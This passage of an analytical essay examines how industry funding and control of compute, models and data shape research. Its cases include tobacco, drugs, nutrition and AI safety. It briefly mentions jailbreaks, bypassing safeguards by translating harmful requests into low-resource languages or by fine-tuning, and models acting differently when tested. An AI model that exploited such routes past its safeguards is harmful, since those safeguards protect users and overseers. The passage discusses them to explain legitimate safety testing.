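Holman and Bruner are less convincing when they argue that money didn't affect the heart researchers' views. They point out that Morganroth advocated the same methods before and after working with industry. But signs of danger were emerging, and money may influence someone by keeping them from changing their mind. Winkle, who did change his mind, lost the contracts. Selection could have produced the false consensus, but influence may have helped sustain it.

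### How honest studies can mislead a policymaker

A sponsor can also leave scientists alone and instead influence what their audience hears. Weatherall and colleagues simulate scientists testing a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one. Policymakers, who start out sceptical, hear directly from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every study and shows the policymakers only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly.

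All the studies are genuine, and the policymakers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Yet in many versions of the simulation, the scientists become more than 99% sure that the new treatment is better, while the policymakers become almost certain that it is worse.

In one of the model's settings, for example, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 55%, and 20 scientists each try the new one on ten patients. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so a policymaker who hears from ten of the scientists sees about ten more successes than failures. But by bad luck, about 26% of studies will have fewer than five successes. That gives the propagandist about five studies to pass on, which together have about 16 more failures than successes. The policymaker has now seen about six more failures than successes, which wrongly favors the old treatment, and further rounds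 of research will widen the gap.

This policymaker would have to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to reach the right answer. Much of the problem is that some studies reach the policymaker twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If the policymaker ignored the repeats, hearing from nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran simulations without double counting and found that the propagandist was weaker but could still mislead.

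Larger studies are a better defence than more small ones. If each scientist tested 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way, and the propagandist would have almost no misleading results to send to policymakers. Adding more scientists who run small studies may not help, because policymakers have time to listen to only a limited number of people, while the propagandist can search the whole field for unlucky results.

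The propagandist can also run studies and publish only the convenient ones. With money for 1,000 patients, the most misleading plan is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the ones where the treatment failed. This costs more than selectively sharing other people's studies, and readers may discount research with a company's name on it. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often more effective.

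A journalist with no agenda can do some of the same harm. If a reporter always presents one study from each side, the policymakers in the simulation still reach the truth, but much more slowly. However, these simulated policymakers never suspect that anyone is filtering the evidence, so they are easier to fool than a wary official would be.

### How large the measured effect is

A funding effect is a measured tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other research does. One of the largest on record was found in 1998, when Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero analysed 106 reviews of existing studies on passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

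The 88 is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. If 10% of the other reviews had found passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of the industry-linked reviews did, or nine times the share. Three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had paid for them, so most readers couldn't see the pattern.

The most thorough measurement, for drugs and medical devices, is much smaller. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rated the evidence for this second figure as low quality.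 Only four papers compared reports of harm, too few to settle whether sponsorship affects them.

Sismondo infers from these figures that company funding biases trials. But as with Goldman's cancer drug example, the companies may instead have backed better drugs.

That explanation can't account for differences between reviews that ask the same question about the same product. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews, with 18 conclusions between them, of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing which reviews had financial ties to the food industry. Reviews with such ties were five times as likely as the others to find no clear link. Because the sample was so small, the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 19.3, and the direction of the effect is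 much better established than its size.

Results for artificially sweetened drinks are similar. Reviews were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions when their authors had a conflict of interest with the food industry, according to figures in *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020). Funding from a rival industry appears to have the opposite effect. The original paper, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, found that all four reviews funded by competitors of the sweetener industry reached unfavourable conclusions.

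Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, examined 500 studies of meat and health. Only one of the 63 that the meat industry funded reached an unfavourable conclusion. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an earlier analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, and *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites an analysis of research on e-cigarettes.

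| Subject | Outcome counted | With industry tie | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugary drinks | Reviews finding no clear link to weight gain | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
| Artificially sweetened drinks | Reviews with favourable conclusions | 18 of 22 | 1 of 9 |
| Meat | Studies with favourable conclusions | 75% | 10% |
| Milk, soft drinks and juice | Intervention studies with no unfavourable outcome | 16 of 16 | 12 of 19 |
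| E-cigarettes | Studies that did not find potential harm | 92% | 5% |

The rows define ties differently. The meat row compares industry-funded studies with independently funded ones, while the juice row compares studies funded only by industry with those that had mixed or no industry funding. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis that found a smaller difference, with industry-funded studies reporting 3.2% more positive findings than others. That analysis may not be measuring the same thing, because a positive finding isn't necessarily the one the sponsor wanted.

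None of these comparisons separates selection from influence. The drinks companies could have hired reviewers who already doubted the link with obesity, or the reviewers could have become doubtful after being hired. Comparing each reviewer's work before and after the first payment would help, though it would miss reviewers who would have changed their minds if they hadn't been paid.

### Are sponsored studies worse?

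Many industry scientists resent the suspicion. Holman and Bruner quote three who wrote in 2016 that people in industry, government and universities come from the same institutions and often the same laboratories, so distrusting the industry ones is "seemingly illogical". Cochrane's findings partly support them. Sponsored and other studies did about equally well on the usual quality checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of those patients. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

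Those checks assess how well a study answers its question, but a sponsor can gain its advantage by choosing the question. A perfectly run trial of whether a drug steadies the heartbeat would pass them all without revealing that the drug kills people. Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. A check of methods alone would miss this too.

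Sponsored research is sometimes of lower quality. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, had weaker methods on average when industry supported them. Part of the difference arose because the comparison group included Cochrane reviews, which are unusually rigorous and aren't allowed to take industry support.

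A funding effect describes a group of studies and is little help in judging any one of them. Suppose sponsored drug trials would have had the same mix of results as other trials if they had not been sponsored. A ratio of 1.27 then implies that about 21% of their favourable results are due to sponsorship. On the same assumption, the ratio of 5 for the sugary drinks reviews implies that about 80% of the "no clear link" conclusions are due to the industry tie. A reader could reasonably rely on one sponsored drug trial with modest caution, but should want a second opinion on one sponsored drinks review.

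The 21% would be too high if companies back better drugs, and too low if everyone else has already adopted the method that suits them. It also doesn't identify which trials went wrong. Even a trial's full data and original plan don't show how many other trials the sponsor ran but didn't publish.

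## University researchers' reliance on company computing power, models and data

University researchers who take no company money may still depend on AI companies for computing power, access to models and records of how people use them. A scientist who doubts a drug company's trial can often buy the drug and run another trial, but researchers who doubt a company's claim about its frontier model are in a weaker position because the company controls the model. This dependence affects research on both present harms, such as bad medical advice, and catastrophic risk, such as whether a model would resist human control.

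### What studying a frontier model requires

| What the researcher needs | Who controls it | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| An interface for sending the model questions | The developer, which can close an account | Can a user trick the model into giving dangerous instructions? |
| The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The developer, unless it publishes them | What happens inside the model when it gives a false answer? |
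| Training data and code | The developer, which seldom publishes them | Had the model already seen the test questions? |
| Records of use and incident reports | The developer, or a company that built a product on the model | How often do real users get dangerous advice? |
| Computing power | Mostly large technology companies | Would a model trained differently behave better? |

Universities build very few leading models on their own. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an interface and did not release the training code for 80. The list is hand-picked and incomplete, but a fuller count would have to be very different to show that universities build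 a large share of leading models.

Computing power is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that private companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the computers they use from their cloud partners. A cloud company that gives a university free computing may therefore also earn money from a frontier lab.

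*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that a typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI) at a time, and that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. This shortage limits researchers' ability to audit existing AI as well as to invent new things. Neil Thompson of MIT says one way to check a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, which takes resources.

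Thompson, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed described the gap between companies and universities in a 2023 article in *Science*. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* reports that company models were then 29 times larger than academic ones on average, and that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier.

More new AI PhDs have since gone into academia. Stanford HAI's figures for the United States and Canada show their number rising from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number going into industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. Industry's share of those who took jobs in industry, academia or government fell from 77% to 65%. Universities now employ more people who could scrutinise frontier models from outside the companies, but an academic post doesn't in itself give them access to those models.

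### Credits, access programmes and early access

Companies give academics several kinds of access. The simplest is credit that can be spent only on the company's own cloud computers or models. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 papers to test whether such support is associated with the choice of model. Papers that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable papers to use an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Papers that acknowledged time on a research supercomputer or donated hardware, which can run any model, were 1.1 points more likely to use one.

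This is weak evidence that credits steer research. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. The gap halves when the analysis adjusts for model size, and among papers whose authors' countries are known, it shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Researchers who already wanted to use a closed model also had more reason to apply for credits. But if there is an effect, it matters for work on AI risk, because researchers who study a closed model can't examine its internal workings.

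Researcher access programmes offer selected applicants free or deeper use of a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps an application, and say that some rejected applicants never hear back. OpenAI also has a network of outside testers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI commissions each project, chooses who works on it and may use some members for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers can find serious flaws, but OpenAI decides what they examine.

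Researchers need a company's invitation to get access to its unreleased models. Companies get public credit for giving this access. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its varied work with external testers. A company that wants this credit has a reason to invite outsiders, but also to prefer those who won't embarrass it. Readers of the resulting reports can't see who was passed over or who wasn't invited back.

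### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can pay to use a released model, but the terms of service may forbid the most useful tests. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others banned techniques that safety testers rely on, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). A company could close a tester's account without giving a reason, and the tester might need that account for other research.

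Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they describe in detail, Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, showed with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account without warning or refund, which cost hundreds of dollars.

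They proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, which usually allow publication after about 90 days. US companies could otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under copyright law's ban on getting around technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not close these researchers' accounts, or would reopen the accounts after an independent appeal. Universities or a public body could vet researchers in advance, so that the company would no longer choose who evaluates it.

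The obvious objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, judged afterwards, so anyone who broke the reporting rules would lose it. This works for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company that leaves an account open while somebody extracts instructions for a weapon can't take the instructions back. Vetting by universities deals with that problem better, although it favours people with a university to vouch for them.

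Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety as well as security research. Meta and Anthropic also had safe harbours for security research, but they kept "sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, which leaves little protection for a researcher whose results embarrass the company.

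In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find flaws in their software, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any business can adopt (HackerOne 2026). A business that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to take legal action over it. The protection is voluntary and applies to research that the tester reports to the business. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic, for example, tells researchers in its disclosure policy to notify the company before publishing a vulnerability, though it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

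### Public computing schemes

Governments have begun to supply computing power themselves. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers both time on research computers and credits donated by companies. The European Union's counterpart is its joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, and the AI "factories" attached to it. Trišović and Sivaloganathan point out that NAIRR still has no permanent authorisation in law, so a researcher planning a five-year project can't be sure it will last.

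The mixture matters because, if company credits do draw researchers towards closed models, a public scheme that hands out credits passes on some of the dependence it was meant to relieve. Trišović and Sivaloganathan conclude that the two kinds of support are not interchangeable. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* raises a more basic worry that researchers at poorer institutions may not get these resources at all, or may not know how to use them.

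Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of public-sector clusters has grown 1.8-fold a year and that of private clusters 2.7-fold. At those rates, public capacity shrinks by a third each year relative to private capacity. A university can still examine a frontier lab without matching its computing power, and a modest public cluster is enough for many experiments on open-weight models. But more public computing power, however much, would not give researchers access to a closed model's weights or to what its users have typed.

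### Questions that outsiders cannot answer

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of information that only the companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to fine-tune models, and internal measures of safety and reliability. Without this information, outsiders can show that a failure is possible but usually can't tell how common it is.

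Suppose a university team sends a chatbot 1,000 messages from imaginary users in a mental health crisis and gets ten dangerous replies, a failure rate of about 1%. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in 1,000 involves a crisis, it gives about 1,000 dangerous replies a day. If only one in 100,000 does, it gives about ten. The estimate of harm varies a hundredfold depending on how common crisis conversations are, which only the company can look up. The 1% may also be wrong, because real users write differently from researchers and may talk to the chatbot for hours.

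Companies do release some of this information. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. But Strauss and colleagues note that it covers Anthropic's consumer app and not the traffic from businesses that build products on Anthropic's models. Academics who rely on Clio's results will therefore all lack data on that business traffic.

The missing data could bias expert opinion in either direction. If a company publishes only its reassuring figures, experts will underestimate the risk. Outsiders who can collect only striking failures, without knowing how rare they are, may overestimate it.

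Companies sometimes lack the relevant measurements themselves. In spring 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it agree with them too readily. OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific evaluations tracking such flattery in deployment, according to the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of work by Strauss and colleagues. Outside researchers would have learned little about the problem even with access to all of OpenAI's existing measurements, but they could have measured it themselves with a sample of the conversations.

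Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to share records in tiers. Researchers would get limited samples, approved auditors could search the full records, and regulators could obtain more detail. Companies object to disclosure partly because the records might be used against them in court, so the proposal would give some legal protection to those that share them. Privacy is the harder problem, since people tell chatbots things they would not want a researcher to read. The proposal would add statistical noise to the records to hide individuals. This works for common events but tends to blur the rare ones that matter most for serious harm.

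### Does fear of losing access discourage criticism?

Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers, fearing reprisal from companies, had delayed work, shared findings only with close contacts, or chosen milder tests than the risks called for, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They call this an imperfect sample because it leaves out anyone whom fear had already driven away from the subject. The sample could also overstate the problem, since people who have had trouble with a company are more likely to join a campaign for protection.

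Most details of the account suspensions were withheld to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check whether a company was punishing criticism or had mistaken research for abuse. Closing accounts after unwelcome publications would be the worse source of bias, because it discourages researchers from reaching particular conclusions. An automatic filter that suspends anyone who sends hundreds of jailbreaks also discourages work on the topic, but it affects the company's critics and admirers alike.

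Southen's case looks more like the second kind, though it is only one case, at an image-generation company. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules. More than 350 people signed a public letter criticising the companies they rely on, which they probably would not have done if fear had silenced the field. However, a joint letter is safer than a solo paper, and nobody lost a research project by signing it. Finding out how much criticism is missing would require asking researchers, including those who no longer work on AI safety, which studies they had dropped.

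### What researchers can do without permission

Researchers can do much useful work without a company's consent. Once they have downloaded an open-weight model, they can attack it, retrain it and study its internals on a private computer, without an account that a company could suspend. Of the papers in Trišović and Sivaloganathan's sample that used or built on a model, 91.8% did so with an open-weight one in 2023–2025, down from 95.8% in 2018–2022. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences. Academics led 4,851 of the papers and company researchers led 1,425. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most popular subject, and accepted papers used a median of four GPUs.

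Four GPUs is also about what a typical academic has, so the figure may reflect the hardware researchers had rather than what they needed to answer their questions. Only 13% of the papers dealt with the initial training of a model, the stage that uses the most computing power.

Academics may even have an advantage in exploring ideas that companies don't. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, measured how unusual each paper's combinations of cited sources were. In 2020 the median score for purely academic teams was 2.8 times that for purely industry teams. Drawing on unusual combinations of sources may make academics' errors less like those of company researchers, though it doesn't prove that their ideas are good.

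Outsiders can also test closed models through cheap interfaces. Testers have found that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data can get past a model's safeguards, and that customers can remove safeguards through the retraining services companies sell. But Longpre and colleagues explain that the company can change or withdraw the model halfway through a study, and that a tester who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a separate filter.

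Findings from open-weight models don't always carry over to closed ones, which may have different training and extra filters. The findings are most convincing when the same test works on both. A result from Llama can at best justify testing a particular frontier model for the same behavior, such as acting differently when it detects a test.

Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to sort the papers for a study in which they accuse OpenAI and its rivals of neglecting real-world harms. Trišović and Sivaloganathan also used OpenAI models for their study of scientists' reliance on closed models. Both teams needed only ordinary access to the models, because the evidence they needed was in published papers.

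## Company grants, fellowships and dual posts in universities

Technology companies also pay university researchers directly, through grants, fellowships and second jobs. Estimates of how common these ties are vary widely, mainly because studies differ in whether they count professors or papers, and in whether they include old internships or only funders named in a paper's acknowledgements.

### The Grey Hoodie study

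The best-known count, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), covers all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto as of 2020. It used websites and CVs to record whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. A wider measure added company funding during a doctorate or postdoctoral post and any past work for one of the companies, including internships and consulting. The study placed professors in an ethics group if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

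Many professors had published too little about their careers to be classified. The ranges in the table run from the share if none of them had ties to the share if all of them did.

| Professors | Grant or award, where known | Possible range | Any tie, where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29–73% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47–91% |
| 135 working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36–74% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56–93% |
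| 49 with an ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39–71% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65–98% |

The 97% figure is less reliable than it appears. One internship listed on a web page was enough to count a professor as having a tie, but ruling out ties required a fairly complete CV, so professors without ties were more likely to be classed as unknown. The measure is also so broad that it would count Mohamed Abdalla, who once interned at Google, as having a tie.

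The table provides little evidence that companies singled out ethicists. The share with a grant or award was 58% in both the ethics group and AI professors generally. The gap in the wider measure, 97% against 88%, amounts to about three people. Companies were paying for AI research, and the professors who wrote about ethics were mostly AI researchers who received the same kind of money.

Abdalla and Abdalla did not record the size or date of grants, so a small award from 15 years earlier counts the same as a laboratory's main income. They also warn that four elite universities can't represent all of academia, but people who cite the study sometimes omit this warning. For example, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the result to "the large majority of academic CS faculty".

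The study's other well-known figure, 59%, comes from only 17 position papers on the social effects of AI, which Abdalla and Abdalla found in *Nature* and *Science*. Ten of the papers had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies.

### Newer counts

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses acknowledgements to trace the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%, and the rest named no funder.

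These figures are probably too low. Authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding, and a paper that company employees wrote on salary may list no funder. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, so Gnewuch and Ruas had to substitute another. The data stop in 2022, before the frontier labs began jointly funding safety research in 2023.

Company-funded papers were cited more often, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers with none. They made up a tenth of the sample and, judging by the averages, received a little over a fifth of its citations. This may be because companies fund strong researchers and release widely used software, and it doesn't mean the papers are more accurate.

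Two of the paper's other claims about citations are flawed. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% of papers with other outside funding, but the threshold for high impact was 570 citations for the first group and 893 for the second. They also say that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. That figure comes from a correlation of 0.133, which must be squared to give the share of variation explained, so the correct figure is under 2%.

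The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that company-funded papers disproportionately cite one another. The share of their citations that went to other company-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups. But publicly funded and unfunded papers cited their own groups even more disproportionately, so the finding gives little support to the idea that company-funded research is a closed circle.

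Gnewuch and Ruas found that companies funded 11% of papers on language AI between 2018 and 2022. The share of papers with company ties is much higher when measured by authors' employers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers and found that 28% had at least one author affiliated with a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Fewer than 3% of the papers had only company authors, so most of the company-linked papers were collaborations with academics.

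The most careful recent search for hidden ties comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors with recent links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had recently worked for one of these companies, taken its money or collaborated with its staff.

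However, only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such a link. The best-connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support, and authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a link. If AI risk research follows the same pattern, a legislator who invites the best-known professors will get people with company links far more often than one who picks professors at random.

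Even this search probably missed a lot. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public funding records with the CVs of some journal editors. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public records.

### How academics adapt to company money

Interviews can reveal changes in research direction that a list of grants can't. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics from six university AI networks in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023. Some said they had adjusted their research to match what companies wanted. Others kept their research much the same but described it in terms companies would like.

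The pressure to work with companies often came from universities and governments. Public funders wanted research with practical impact, which usually meant involving a company, and an academic's promotion could depend on bringing in a corporate partner. One humanities scholar described making a pragmatic choice to "shape a research agenda that could get funded". A researcher who needs a company's help to get public money still depends on companies.

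Several of the academics interviewed worried more about companies losing interest in their work than about interference. That worry is a sign of dependence, and it gives them a reason to avoid annoying a partner, even one that never asks for anything. The interviews can't show how common such caution is, partly because some participants were referred by others, but they do provide direct evidence that companies influence what some academics study.

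### Professors with two employers

In a dual post, a professor works for a university and a company at the same time. Terms vary by contract, but Yue (2023) describes the usual bargain in *I, Google*. The company offers higher pay, computing power, private data and engineering help. In return, it gains influence over research topics. It may also require a committee's approval before publication, ask the researcher to work with product teams, or press for discoveries to become its intellectual property. Some researchers accept lower pay to keep the right to publish.

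Senior AI researchers are scarce, so they can often negotiate to keep their students and run their university research as they like. Yue gives the example of Joelle Pineau, who spent half the week at McGill University and the other half as a research executive at Facebook. Pineau had given up teaching and worked mostly on healthcare projects at McGill, where Google, Samsung and Huawei partly funded her research.

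A company's approval rules can affect the papers a professor writes there without affecting the professor's university papers. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain topics. A professor who wrote a paper with Google's team would have faced that review, directly or through co-authors, but could have published with university colleagues without it unless the contract said otherwise.

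Yue used this split to estimate how company involvement affects research. Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a company and a university affiliation on the same paper, and compared papers that each wrote with different teams in the same year. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, while other papers averaged 38. Most of that gap arises because companies hire researchers who were already highly cited. Among papers by the same researcher, those with full company involvement received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical method.

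With company teams, the researchers also did more work in computer science and engineering, and less on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics, than they did with university teams. Yue compared each researcher's work with both teams, so the difference can't be due to companies hiring people with other interests. But a professor with an idea about medicine may take it to the university team, in which case the company affects where the work happens but not what the professor studies. The comparison also can't rule out that companies blocked some papers, which would make the published ones look better than the research as a whole.

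Readers often can't tell from a paper that an author holds a dual post. In 56% of the papers in Yue's sample, no author listed a company affiliation, even though at least one held a dual post that year. Yue's explanation is that professors tend to leave the company out when they write with their university team.

This matters most when professors give policy advice. Casper and colleagues discuss the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, in which 17 authors argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching regulation. Five of them had company positions that the article didn't mention. Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name the companies.

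The undisclosed posts don't make the argument wrong, and 12 other people signed it. But a policymaker who thought it was the view of 17 disinterested academics would have given it too much weight.

### What AI companies pay outside safety researchers to do

Frontier labs now fund outside research on whether AI systems will stay under human control, a question that bears directly on catastrophic risk. Their funding programmes differ most in who chooses the projects.

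Companies have the least control over the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute runs. *The Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its backers, alongside governments and philanthropic funders. The project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and can also provide cloud computing and credits for using AI models. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

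OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would fund additional projects that had already passed review. It also said that the field needed "uncorrelated work" from outside the labs, in case today's main methods fail. OpenAI could refuse to contribute again if it disliked the results, but the whole programme would lose the money, so an individual researcher has little reason to please the company.

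The companies are much closer to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of a little over $10 million in company and philanthropic money. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, now manages the fund itself, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

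In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced grants totalling more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The recipients included Apollo Research, FAR.AI, the University of Toronto and Morgan State University. The Forum's earlier *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* restricted funding to research on deployed versions of models and said that the first grants would go to researchers the fund had approached. The restriction excluded unreleased models, which outsiders already find the hardest to study.

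Anthropic's fellowships give the company more direct influence. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows work full-time for four months on a project that fits Anthropic's research priorities, mentored by the company's researchers. They receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, so each fellowship is worth roughly $125,000. Fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, and they aim to produce a public result such as a paper. More than 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. The programme helps newcomers enter the field, but they learn which problems matter from one company's staff.

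EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the funded teams will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service, for safety research on open-weight models.

A right to publish protects researchers once they have the money, but it doesn't affect which projects get funded. The AI Safety Fund's 11 new projects include ways to detect AI agents that are scheming, tests of whether AI could help people cause large-scale harm, and cybersecurity evaluations. All of this could be valuable, and some of it could embarrass the donors. But none of the project titles mentions whether companies should slow down or stop building more capable models, a question that affects the companies' interests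 much more directly.

### Is Big Tech behaving like Big Tobacco?

In "The Grey Hoodie Project", Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit scientists. They argue that both industries spent more on universities when public opinion turned against them and regulation seemed likely. They say this money could help companies in both industries improve their image, influence universities, steer research and identify sympathetic academics.

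They write that most academic work comes from skilled people with good intentions, and that regular contact with a funder can influence someone without either side planning it. They do not allege that companies have bought researchers, or claim to know what technology companies intend. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they chose the comparison with tobacco partly for its emotional force. Early readers had been defensive about their funding, and mentioning tobacco made them think more critically. That may be good teaching, but it is also a reason to examine each part of the comparison separately.

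Like tobacco companies, AI companies fund people who might criticise them, but they differ in what they are willing to fund. The lawyers who controlled much of the tobacco money refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, whereas the AI Safety Fund asks researchers to look for dangers.

The tobacco and technology industries both have a lot to lose from regulation, and academics have helped both in policy debates. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a former Google policy employee who described using a professor to influence policy. Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence about AI with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, and the wording is strikingly similar. Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, because honest scientists routinely ask for more evidence.

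AI companies have more control over the evidence than tobacco companies did, because anyone could study smokers. Outsiders can't easily settle disputes like the one that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including by deleting evidence. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

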